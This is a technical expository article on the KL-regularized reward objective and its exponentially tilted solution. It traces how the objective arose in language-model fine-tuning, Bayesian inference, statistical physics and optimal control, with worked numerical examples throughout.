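# Repeated discovery of KL-regularized objectives in control, inference, text generation and preference learning

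## The shared objective and its exact solution

KL-regularized reward maximization is an optimization problem that appears in machine learning, control theory and statistics. The goal is to start with an existing probability distribution, such as a trained language model, and find another that earns a higher average reward while staying close to the first. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, determines the penalty for moving away. The problem has an exact solution that can be written in one line. Researchers in optimal control, probabilistic inference, text generation and preference learning derived it in different ways and gave it different names.

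### Policies, rewards and the price of moving

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. The argument below needs only the probabilities of whole texts. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does, a *policy* is a probability distribution over actions. A language model is then a policy whose actions are texts, and π(y) is the probability that the policy π produces the text y. If there is a prompt, every probability depends on it, and the results hold for each prompt separately.

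A reward r(y) assigns each text y a number, higher for better texts. It can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a second model that predicts human judgments. The expected reward of a policy π is the average reward of its outputs, Σ π(y) r(y).

Suppose a model can answer a request for directions in only three ways: a brush-off with probability 0.5, a vague answer with probability 0.3 and an exact answer with probability 0.2. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the expected reward is 0.7. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the vague answer to the exact one adds 0.01, however much has already shifted. If training only raises expected reward, it can therefore stop improving only when the policy gives the exact answer every time. The same holds for any reward with a single best output, because an average equals its largest value only when all the weight is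 on that value.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two better-known failures, poor exploration and a badly specified reward. The collapsed policy would be optimal even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite reports of collapse making text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They also argue that a full distribution is useful even to a translator who wants only the best translation, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because a model's single most probable output is often a poor one.

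The remedy is to charge for distance from the original model. For two distributions p and q, the KL divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ],

with natural logarithms. It is the average, over samples from p, of how much more probable each sample is under p than under q, on a log scale. It is zero only when p and q are equal, and the order matters. From the always-exact policy to the original model the divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.609. In the opposite order it is infinite, because the original model produces replies that the always-exact policy never gives. To estimate the penalty during training, engineers sample texts from the policy, score them under both models and average the difference in log-probability. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on training language models, does this in a few lines of code.

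Let π0 be the reference distribution, the one that the policy pays to leave. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π0),

where β, a positive number, is the price in reward of one unit of divergence. At β = 1 the always-exact policy scores 2 − 1.609 = 0.391, which is worse than the 0.7 that the model earns with no training at all. Some policy in between must do better than both.

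### Deriving the solution

Any reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so the two parts of the objective fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log [ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ].

The numerator is nearly a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it does not add up to one. Its sum over all outputs is the partition function,

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β),

and dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution,

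π⋆(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Put Z π⋆(y) in place of the numerator. Since the probabilities π(y) add up to one, the factor Z leaves the sum as a constant, and what remains is a KL divergence:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The second penalizes π for differing from the tilted distribution, rather than from π0 as in the original objective.

The last step is Gibbs' inequality: a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only between equal distributions. It follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = π⋆(y)/π(y) and average over the outputs that π can produce:

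−KL(π, π⋆) = Σ π(y) log [ π⋆(y)/π(y) ] ≤ Σ π⋆(y) − Σ π(y) ≤ 0.

No policy can therefore score above β log Z, and the tilted distribution is the only one that reaches it.

The argument needs no calculus or Lagrange multipliers. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same result and several classical theorems from one line of algebra and the non-negativity of KL divergence. The only condition is that Z is finite, which always holds when there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper bound.

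The exact solution is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of length 100. Most practical methods in this area approximate the tilted distribution without computing Z.

### The three replies, solved

At β = 1, tilting multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, giving 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.350. The tilted distribution's KL divergence from the reference is 0.323, so the objective is 1.027, which equals log Z, as the identity requires. Every other policy's objective is lower by that policy's KL divergence from the tilted distribution. This gap is 0.327 for the untrained model, which scores 0.700, and 0.637 for the always-exact policy, which scores 0.391.

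At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.389 and 54.598, Z is 13.636, and the solution has probabilities 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. The table also includes a high and a low value of β.

| β | Brush-off | Vague | Exact | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
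| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

Z cancels in the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities. The odds of the exact answer against the brush-off are 0.4 in the reference model, and tilting at β = 1 multiplies them by e², to about 2.96. In general, a reward advantage of β multiplies the odds by e.

### One identity, three readings

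Most engineers read the objective as a reward with a penalty. On this reading, one can subtract β log [π(y)/π0(y)] from the reward of each sampled text and run any reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The adjusted reward then depends on the policy being trained, which normally adds a second term to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that this term averages to zero here, so the ordinary policy gradient is still correct.

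The same paper proves that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π, π⋆), so the objective can be read as the divergence from a fixed target instead of a trade-off between reward and penalty. The equivalence holds even when the policy cannot match the target exactly. Among the distributions a neural network can represent, the best for the objective is the one with the smallest divergence from the tilted distribution π⋆. This divergence is a reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own samples. The forward KL has the same target but can favor a different approximation. Korbak and colleagues also point out that a target built by scoring texts one at a time cannot express a requirement about the whole collection, such as that half of all generated biographies should be about women.

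In the Bayesian reading, π0 is a prior over texts before preferences are considered, r(y)/β is the log-likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley define the likelihood with a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal, which is true with probability exp(r(y)/β). Probabilities cannot exceed one, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this, and it changes Z but not the tilted distribution. In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward makes the three replies optimal with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1 at β = 1. Applying Bayes' rule to the prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then gives a posterior of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. For a policy that differs from the posterior, J(π)/β is a lower bound on the log-probability of optimality. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which variational inference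 maximizes when the exact posterior cannot be computed.

From here the same three researchers argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They observe that reward maximization collapses without the divergence term, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, and conclude that the divergence must be responsible for the good results. The identity cannot settle that dispute, because the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions of this objective have the same optimum and the same gradient. The Bayesian description is useful in practice because it separates choosing the target from approximating it, and either step can fail while the other succeeds. It also covers methods that involve no training, such as discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again, which samples from a posterior.

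They concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain the empirical finding that expected reward in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted distribution explains this only partly, because real training runs need not follow the path of exact solutions. For a small tilt, the gain in expected reward is close to the square root of 2 × V × KL, where V is the variance of the reward under the reference. In the three-reply example, V is 0.61, and at β = 1 the formula gives a gain of 0.628, compared with an actual gain of 0.650.

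### What β does at its limits

As β grows without bound, exp(r(y)/β) approaches 1 for every output, so the tilted distribution approaches the reference. As β shrinks to zero, the probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, and the value of the objective approaches that reward. If a single output has the highest reward, the distribution collapses onto it, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

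The limit is different when several answers tie for the highest reward. Suppose the vague answer also earned a reward of 2. Then as β falls to zero, the two good answers keep their reference proportions, and their probabilities approach 0.6 and 0.4. This case matters because many current rewards are pass or fail, as when a program checks a proof or runs a test. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for such rewards the tilted distribution converges to the reference conditioned on passing, which is the closest to the reference of all policies that always pass. At exactly β = 0, however, all policies that always pass score equally, so one that repeats a single correct answer ties with one that keeps the full variety of correct answers.

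The convergence holds for the ideal solution, but a restricted family of policies can converge to a different distribution. Dymetman tests this on a toy problem with 27 possible three-token sequences, of which the nine that begin and end with the same token pass. The policies choose the third token by looking only at the second, so none of them can represent the ideal limit. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token throughout. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one sequence. The same family contains better approximations to the ideal limit, but they pass less often, and when the penalty on divergence is small, the pass rate dominates the objective. The toy problem cannot show how large the effect is in a real language model, and the paper presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction. The claim is consistent with reports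 from several groups that training on pass-or-fail rewards raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall below that of the original model.

The value of β also means little on its own. Doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the solution unchanged. With a pass-or-fail reward, the β that yields a 90% pass rate depends on the reference's pass rate. By Dymetman's formula, it is about 0.23 for a reference that passes 10% of the time, about 0.45 for one that passes half the time, and infinite for one already at 90%. Experiments that hold β fixed across different base models are therefore hard to compare.

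Lambert reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, have no KL penalty against a reference model. In a recipe Lambert worked on for agents that use a terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to zero. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, and that in long tasks with tools a more pressing problem is the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly different copy that generates the samples. The exact solution no longer describes the training objective for these systems. Training on the policy's own samples still tends to favour solutions near the starting model, according to work that Lambert cites, but this is an empirical tendency that the identity does not imply.

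### Older forms in statistics and physics

This mathematics is older than the AI papers that use it. In 1902 the physicist J. Willard Gibbs showed that, at a given temperature, the canonical distribution, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy, minimizes the average log-probability plus the average energy divided by temperature. If reward is negative energy, β is temperature and the reference is uniform, this is the KL-regularized problem with its solution. The name "temperature" for β and the term "partition function" both come from statistical physics.

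Reweighting by an exponential has a separate history in insurance. The actuary Fredrik Esscher used it in 1932 to study the risk that claims pose to an insurer, and Harald Cramér built on it in a 1938 paper, available in English since 2018 as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*. Cramér wanted the probability that a large number of claims adds up to far more than expected. The central limit theorem is unreliable that far from the average, so he multiplied the distribution of a single claim y by exp(hy) and divided by the total, which he called R. If y is the reward and h is 1/β, then R is Z and the result is the tilted distribution. *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (2024) explains that this gives more weight to larger values, which moves the mean to the right. The central limit theorem is then accurate in the region of interest, and undoing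 the tilt gives the probability he wanted. Statisticians now call the step exponential tilting or the Esscher transform. Cramér used it to estimate small probabilities and did not present the tilted distribution as the optimum of any objective.

E. T. Jaynes turned Gibbs's result into a rule of reasoning. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* traces the rule to a 1957 paper, which proposed that someone with partial information should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those consistent with that information. When the information is an average, the answer is again an exponential. Jaynes maximized entropy with the average fixed. The KL-regularized objective instead penalizes divergence and leaves the average free, but the two approaches are equivalent. *Statistical Analogues of Thermodynamic Extremum Principles* shows for statistical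 mechanics that a minimization without constraints on averages can replace Jaynes's constrained problem. In the example, the β = 1 solution is the closest to the reference among all policies with an expected reward of 1.350.

The general theorem carries the names of Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, who published it in 1975 in their work on the probabilities of rare events. As *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states it, for a distribution P and a function f,

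log ∫ exp(f) dP = sup over Q of { ∫ f dQ − KL(Q, P) },

and the tilted version of P attains the supremum. Setting f = r/β and P = π0 and multiplying by β gives β log Z as the maximum of the KL-regularized objective, for continuous outputs as well as discrete ones. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) brought the formula into reinforcement learning under both of its names, the Gibbs variational principle in thermodynamics and the Donsker–Varadhan formula in probability.

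AI papers still credit different sources for the result. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), on training search agents, attributes it to Donsker and Varadhan. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially the same proof and cites Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues noted that an influential 2019 paper on learning from human preferences had stated the optimal policy without a derivation or reference. They supplied a proof and described it as their own. Dymetman, a co-author of that 2022 paper, now describes the history as independent rediscovery across communities. The algebra is compatible with that description but is weak evidence for it, since anyone who writes down the objective can derive the same solution in a few lines, whether or not they have read the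 earlier work.

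## The route through optimal control and probabilistic inference

Optimal control is the study of how to steer a system, such as a robot arm or a chemical plant, at the lowest total cost. The system passes through a series of states, and its dynamics are the probabilities of each next state. Control theorists usually minimize costs, which are the negatives of the rewards that reinforcement learning maximizes. Between 1996 and 2006, researchers in Prague, Nijmegen and San Diego published control problems whose objective contains a KL divergence or a cost equivalent to one. They wanted problems that a computer could solve, and were not concerned with preventing a policy from collapsing onto one output.

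The usual tool is the cost-to-go v(i), the lowest expected total cost from state i onward. The Bellman equation sets the cost-to-go of a state equal to its immediate cost plus the average cost-to-go of the next state, under the action that makes this sum smallest. A computer can solve this equation backward from the end, but it has to search for the best action at every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

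### Paying to change the dynamics

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), looked for a class of problems in which a formula replaces the search. The controller in these problems has no list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, starting from the uncontrolled dynamics π0(j|i), the probabilities of moving from state i to state j when nobody intervenes. Replacing them with π(j|i) costs KL(π, π0) at that state, on top of a cost q(i) for being there. A move that is impossible without control stays impossible, because its price would be infinite. With β = 1, the Bellman equation is

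v(i) = q(i) + min over π of Σ π(j|i) { log [ π(j|i) / π0(j|i) ] + v(j) }.

The minimization is the KL-regularized problem again, with −v(j) as the reward for reaching state j. Its solution is the tilted distribution,

π⋆(j|i) = π0(j|i) exp(−v(j)) / Σ π0(k|i) exp(−v(k)),

and its minimum is minus the logarithm of the denominator. Hence

v(i) = q(i) − log Σ π0(j|i) exp(−v(j)).

One substitution removes the logarithm. Let z(i) = exp(−v(i)), which is large where the future is cheap. Then

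z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ π0(j|i) z(j).

This is the linear Bellman equation, in which each unknown is a weighted sum of the others, with weights known in advance. Other values of β require dividing every cost by β first.

A small example shows the whole procedure. A raft drifts through two forks in a river, and at each one the current takes it either way with probability 0.5. The left channel ends at a dock, with a cost of 0, or at a waterfall, with a cost of 10. The right channel ends at one of two rocky banks, where the damage has a cost of 1 or 2. The average cost for a raft that only drifts is 3.25.

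The calculation works backward from the four landings, where z = exp(−cost) is 1, 0.00005, 0.3679 and 0.1353. Averaging each pair gives z = 0.5000 in the left channel and 0.2516 in the right. Averaging those two gives 0.3758 at the start, so the lowest achievable total cost is −log 0.3758 = 0.979, of which 0.425 is expected damage and 0.554 is divergence. The best policy goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.5000/0.3758 = 0.665. In the left channel it reaches the dock almost every time, and in the right channel it chooses the less damaging bank with probability 0.731.

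Treating each route as a single output gives the same answer. The four routes each have reference probability 0.25. Multiplying these by exp(−cost) and dividing by their sum, the partition function Z = 0.3758, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.00003, 0.245 and 0.090. Z equals the value of z at the start, so the backward pass computes Z without listing every route. This saves nothing with two forks, but with fifty there are about 10^15 routes. The backward pass needs only one value per place, and if channels rejoin there may be only a few hundred places.

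Todorov used the linear equation to find shortest paths in a network. The method assigns a large fixed cost to every step outside the destination and uses a random walk as the uncontrolled dynamics. As the step cost grows, the ratio of the cost-to-go to the step cost approaches the length of the shortest path. Todorov also used the equation to approximate problems with an ordinary list of actions. On a grid with obstacles and random costs, the approximate costs-to-go closely matched the exact ones (R² = 0.986). A learning method called Z-learning estimates z from samples of the uncontrolled dynamics. It did as well on a small grid as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state, and converged faster on a larger grid.

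### Noise as temperature

A year earlier, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen had derived a linear equation for systems that move continuously. Kappen, who worked in a medical physics department, asked how noise changes the best way to steer a system and how to compute it in high dimensions.

In one dimension, the system moves by dx = (b + u) dt + noise, where b is the drift, u is the control and the noise has variance ν per unit of time. The total cost is ½Ru² per unit of time for control, plus a term that depends on where the system goes. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation for the cost-to-go J, which is hard to solve because it contains the square of J's slope. Kappen substituted J = −λ log ψ. The noise term then produces a second squared slope with the opposite sign, and the two cancel exactly when λ = Rν.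 In several dimensions, the condition requires the control penalty to be small in directions where noise is strong and large where it is weak. Kappen credits the logarithmic substitution to Schrödinger, and its first use in control to a 1978 paper by Fleming.

The solution ψ is the average of exp(−cost/λ) over paths of the uncontrolled system. Physicists call such an average a path integral. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces this method to probabilistic treatments of quantum mechanics from 1966 onward. In practice, one simulates many uncontrolled paths, weights each by exp(−cost/λ), and uses the weighted average of their first random disturbances as the control.

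Noise can change the direction of the best control as well as its size. Suppose a particle must pass through one of two narrow gaps, at positions +1 and −1, after a time T. Kappen's formula for the best control at position x is [tanh(x/νT) − x]/T. With ν = 1, a particle at 0.5 with two units of time left should steer at −0.13, back toward the wall between the gaps, because noise could still carry it to either gap. With half a unit left, it should steer at +0.52, toward the nearer gap. The best strategy switches at T = 1/ν, and a controller that ignores the noise steers toward one gap too early.

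Unguided samples may almost never succeed, a practical weakness of the method that later users of the tilted distribution have also had to face. In a version with wider gaps, cost-to-go estimates from 100,000 unguided paths were off by up to about 6, because most paths hit the wall. Kappen then sampled around the best noise-free routes and corrected the weights for the change. With 100 such paths, the largest error was of order 0.1.

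Kappen's steering cost is a KL divergence, although the 2005 paper does not present it as one. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) give the calculation in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. Over a short time dt, the steered and unsteered positions are normally distributed with the same variance, ν dt, and means that differ by u dt. The KL divergence between these distributions is u² dt/(2ν). Multiplying it by λ = Rν gives the steering cost, ½Ru² dt, so λ is the β of the KL-regularized objective.

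### Designing by an ideal distribution

The idea of replacing an expected cost with a KL divergence is older. Kárný (1996), in *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, started from the complaint that minimizing expected loss is attractive in theory but takes too much computation for most systems. Instead, the engineer describes the desired behavior of the whole system as a probability distribution, called the ideal. Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, state that the engineer should choose the controller that brings the system's behavior closest to the ideal in KL divergence.

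The ideal has two parts. One says how states should evolve, and the other, written I(u|x) here, says which actions u are acceptable in state x. As *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control* (2019) explains, the second part can express constraints on the controller. The solution comes from backward induction and is a randomized policy,

π⋆(u|x) ∝ I(u|x) exp(−d(x,u)),

where d(x,u) is the divergence of the real next state from the ideal one after action u, plus the expected divergence over all later steps. This is again a reference reweighted by an exponential. Kárný started with a target distribution instead of a cost, and an engineer with a cost function can use the tilted distribution as the ideal.

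Kárný's problem differs from Todorov's in that the controller chooses actions, and the system's response to each action is fixed. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) separates the two literatures on this basis, since fully probabilistic design optimizes a randomized policy, while KL control optimizes the transition probabilities themselves. Because the response is fixed, d(x,u) contains an average of logarithms over next states, and no substitution makes the equation linear. Todorov presented linearly solvable problems as the first family with both a closed-form minimization and a linear Bellman equation. Of these two properties, the linear equation was the newer, because Novakova and Kárný had already published a KL-minimizing controller for the same kind of discrete system in *Fully probabilistic control design for Markov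 chains* (1997).

### Choosing actions by conditioning on success

The number 0.3758 in the raft example is also a probability. Suppose each landing counts as a success with probability exp(−cost), which is 1 at the dock, almost 0 at the waterfall, and 0.368 and 0.135 at the two banks. A drifting raft then succeeds with probability 0.3758. Among rafts that succeed, the fraction that went left is 0.665, which is the optimal policy's probability of going left, so using Bayes' rule to condition on success solves this control problem.

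This approach is called control as inference, and Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard presentation. The previous section used one yes-or-no variable for a whole output, but here each step has its own optimality variable, which is true with probability exp(r(s,a)) for state s and action a. Multiplying these probabilities adds the rewards in the exponent, so all the steps are optimal with probability exp(Σ r). Conditioning on that event gives a posterior over trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) that weights each trajectory's original probability by exp(Σ r). To find the policy, an algorithm passes messages backward in time. The message at a state is the probability that every step from there on will be optimal, and it follows the same recursion as Todorov's z.

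Researchers had been turning decisions into inference problems for decades. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* traces the idea of replacing reward with an auxiliary random variable to work by Cooper and Shachter from 1988 and 1992. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) note that some earlier methods made the probability of success proportional to the reward itself rather than to its exponential.

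In 2006, Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey proposed a method for rewards of zero or one that alternates between computing the posterior under the current policy and improving the policy to fit it. Kappen and colleagues compare it with their own approach, KL control. Toussaint and Storkey's method accepts any reward that depends on state and action, whereas KL control requires the cost of acting to be a divergence but needs only one backward pass and no alternation. In 2009, Toussaint applied approximate message passing to robot trajectories and took the most probable controls as the answer, without claiming that they were optimal.

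When a control problem is written as an inference problem, approximate inference methods can be applied to cases that are too large to solve exactly. Kappen and colleagues tested this on a game in which hunters on a grid can catch hares alone or larger stags in pairs. They used a standard message-passing algorithm on a game with ten hunters and 400 squares, which is far too large to solve exactly. Whether the hunters cooperated depended on the weight given to divergence from a random walk. When the weight was high, they stayed close to the random walk and took nearby hares. They paired up for stags when it was one hundredth as large, except for a few hunters too far away to reach one.

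Brian Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy (2010) came from the reverse problem of recovering the rewards that explain someone's observed behavior. Many policies match the same observations on average. The principle selects the one whose actions are most random, given only what the person could know at each step. The entropy is called "causal" because of that condition, and it measures the randomness of the actions but not of the world. The resulting policy maximizes reward plus entropy. With n available actions, the divergence from a uniform reference is log n minus the entropy, so maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference. Levine points out that a non-uniform reference adds no generality, because one can move log π0 into the reward.

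### When the world is random

Conditioning on success gives a poor policy when the agent does not control everything that happens. Suppose the raft has a paddle that works at the first fork but not at the second, where the current determines the raft's path. The average cost is now 5 for the left channel and 1.5 for the right. Bayes' rule still gives a probability of 0.665 for going left, because most successful rafts went left. This policy has an average cost of 3.83, which is worse than drifting.

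The posterior has changed the current as well as the paddling. Given that a raft went left and succeeded, it almost certainly reached the dock, so the calculation treats the waterfall as a negligible risk. Levine traces the error to the backward recursion. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the message at state s, and Q(s,a) the corresponding value of taking action a there. Conditioning gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ],

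where the average is over the random next state s′. One very good outcome can dominate that average however bad the others are, so the policy seeks risk.

The repair is to approximate the posterior with a distribution that cannot change the world. The evidence lower bound of the previous section applies to trajectories too, and Levine builds the approximating distribution from the true dynamics and a free policy. The true dynamics then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound and cancel, which leaves

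log P(success) ≥ E[ Σ r(s,a) − Σ log ( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) ].

The right-hand side is the KL-regularized objective at β = 1. Its recursion averages values instead of their exponentials:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ V(s′) ].

For the raft, the repaired policy goes left with probability 0.029 and incurs expected damage of 1.60. The log-probability of success is −0.979, while the bound is at most −2.163. The gap of 1.185 is the divergence between the repaired policy's trajectories and the posterior. No policy can eliminate it, because that would require changing the current.

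The problem does not arise for a language model that writes a text on its own. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Appending a token leaves exactly one possible next state, so log E[exp V] and E[V] are the same number and the two recursions agree. The exact solution at each step is

π⋆(token | text so far) = π0(token | text so far) × z(text so far plus token) / z(text so far),

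where z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* derives the same form for any problem in which choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state, and Sequence Tutor, a 2017 system for fine-tuning sequence generators, used KL control for this kind of problem.

This exemption holds only if the prompt is fixed. If prompts are random and one conditions on success across all of them, the posterior shifts toward easy prompts, which is why Levine's repair freezes the starting state as well as the dynamics. The exemption also requires that only the model adds to the text. If a system reads search results or a user's replies midway, its dynamics are random again, and training it to imitate its successful runs can reward gambles that succeeded by luck.

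### A dispute over what a controller can reach

Rawlik and colleagues raised a related objection to KL control itself. Kappen and colleagues minimize over distributions of trajectories and derive the control from the result, which works only if some policy can produce the optimal distribution. Rawlik and colleagues note that Todorov had acknowledged that, for discrete problems, the controller must be able to set the transition probabilities at will. For continuous states, Kappen and colleagues had said that their method applies when noise and control enter the system in the same way and the control cost is inversely proportional to the noise. Rawlik and colleagues disputed that claim with a one-step, one-dimensional example.

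For example, suppose a system starts at position 2. The controller adds a push u at a cost of u²/2, noise with variance 1 follows, and the final position x costs x²/2. Tilting the uncontrolled distribution gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.5, at a cost of 1.347. No policy can produce this distribution, because a fixed push shifts the mean but leaves the variance at 1, and a random push can only increase the variance. The best push is −1, at a cost of 1.5.

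The objection is correct for discrete time, but the gap closes as the steps shrink. If the controller can push twice during the same period, with the noise divided between the two steps, the minimum cost falls to 1.417. With ten pushes it is 1.359, and with continuous correction it is exactly 1.347. The cost falls because frequent small pushes can narrow the distribution, which one large push cannot do. The objection therefore does not affect Kappen's 2005 continuous-time result, and Rawlik and colleagues had left that case for later work. The 2012 version of Kappen and colleagues' paper presents the Gaussian problem as a continuous-time limit and acknowledges that many control problems lie outside the KL class. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* keeps the policy separate from the transition distribution and notes that one generally cannot solve for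 the policy exactly.

This dispute and the optimism problem have the same cause. A tilted distribution over trajectories reweights everything random in them, including the parts the agent cannot influence. Rawlik and colleagues propose a remedy close to Levine's later one. They search only among distributions that some policy can produce, and take the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. They prove that if the policies must be deterministic and the reference is uniform, this search is exactly ordinary optimal control.

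### Reweighting the previous policy

Restricting the minimization to deterministic policies brings back the difficult search, so Rawlik and colleagues also allow stochastic ones. The minimization then has a closed-form solution, but that solution is a compromise between lowering the expected cost and staying close to the reference policy, so it doesn't minimize the expected cost. They therefore repeat the minimization, using each solution as the next reference. The expected cost falls in every round that changes the policy, because the new policy's expected cost plus its divergence from the old policy cannot exceed the old policy's expected cost.

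In a one-step problem, k rounds with penalty coefficient β, each using the previous policy as the reference, give the same result as a single round with coefficient β/k. For the three replies in the previous section, two rounds at β = 1 give the solution for β = 0.5, because tilting twice by exp(r) is the same as tilting once by exp(2r). As the rounds continue, the influence of the original reference disappears. A penalty against the previous policy limits the size of each update, while a penalty against a fixed reference limits the total distance from that reference, even though the two objectives have the same form in any single round.

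Rawlik and colleagues released their work early, as part of a doctoral progress report, because they had learned that Kappen's group had an overlapping algorithm called Dynamic Policy Programming. They describe the group's work as independent and parallel, with a different motivation and derivation.

Researchers in policy search, the branch of reinforcement learning that improves a policy directly from its own trials, had also arrived at exponential weights. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1997 how to treat reinforcement learning with immediate rewards as a statistical fitting problem. Reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal applied to robot control in 2007, samples actions from the current policy, weights each one exponentially by its reward, and fits a new policy to the weighted examples. With weights of exp(r), a large sample from the current policy approximates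 its tilted distribution at β = 1, and fitting a policy to the weighted sample by maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL.

Relative entropy policy search, which Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün published in 2010, uses a constraint instead of a penalty. It maximizes expected reward while keeping the divergence from the observed data below a chosen bound. The solution again has exponential weights, and the bound determines the temperature. Kappen and colleagues note the resemblance to KL control and say that the divergence in this line of work balances the new data against the old policy. The aim was to preserve what the robot had already learned, which is closer to the later concern with language models than to the search for tractable equations.

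### Separate prices for policy and dynamics

Levine writes that KL control, maximum entropy reinforcement learning and related methods share one objective despite their different derivations. This holds when each action determines the next state, but it needs a qualification when the dynamics are random. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues make that qualification precise in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025). They let the optimizer choose both a policy and a set of imagined dynamics, each with its own weighted KL term. The weight on the policy term is positive. The weight on the dynamics term can be positive, which makes the imagined dynamics favor good outcomes, or negative, which makes them favor bad ones.

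The example of the raft with the useless paddle at the second fork shows the effect. In this table, the penalty weight on the policy stays at 1 and only the penalty weight on the dynamics changes.

| Price on dynamics | Formulation | Cost assigned to left | Cost assigned to right | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditioning on success | 0.69 | 1.38 | 66.5% |
| 5 | Milder optimism | 2.83 | 1.48 | 20.5% |
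| No change allowed | Variational version | 5.00 | 1.50 | 2.9% |
| −5 | Pessimism | 7.17 | 1.52 | 0.4% |

Maximum causal entropy, Levine's repaired objective and each round of Rawlik and colleagues' iteration belong in the third row. So does Kárný's design, if the ideal is the tilted distribution. Removing the penalty on the policy gives two older problems. If the dynamics are fixed, the problem is ordinary stochastic control, which always sends this raft right. If the dynamics can change subject to a penalty, it is risk-sensitive control, in which costs enter through an exponential. The pessimistic kind is closely related to robust control, where the engineer plans for the worst dynamics within some distance of the model.

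The framework also shows why the linear Bellman equation is rare. Let βP and βD be the weights on the KL penalties for the policy and the dynamics. In the backward recursion, the average over next states is raised to the power βD/βP, so the equation is linear only when the two weights are equal. Bhole and colleagues find that two other convenient properties of KL control also require equal weights. These are the ability to estimate the solution by sampling the uncontrolled system and the ability to solve a combined task by mixing the solutions of simple ones. With random dynamics, these properties therefore come with optimism. If the dynamics are deterministic, the imagined dynamics cannot differ from the real ones at any finite penalty weight, and the distinction between the rows of the table disappears. Todorov's controllers avoid the conflict in another way, since they can actually change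 the transition probabilities and are penalized for doing so.

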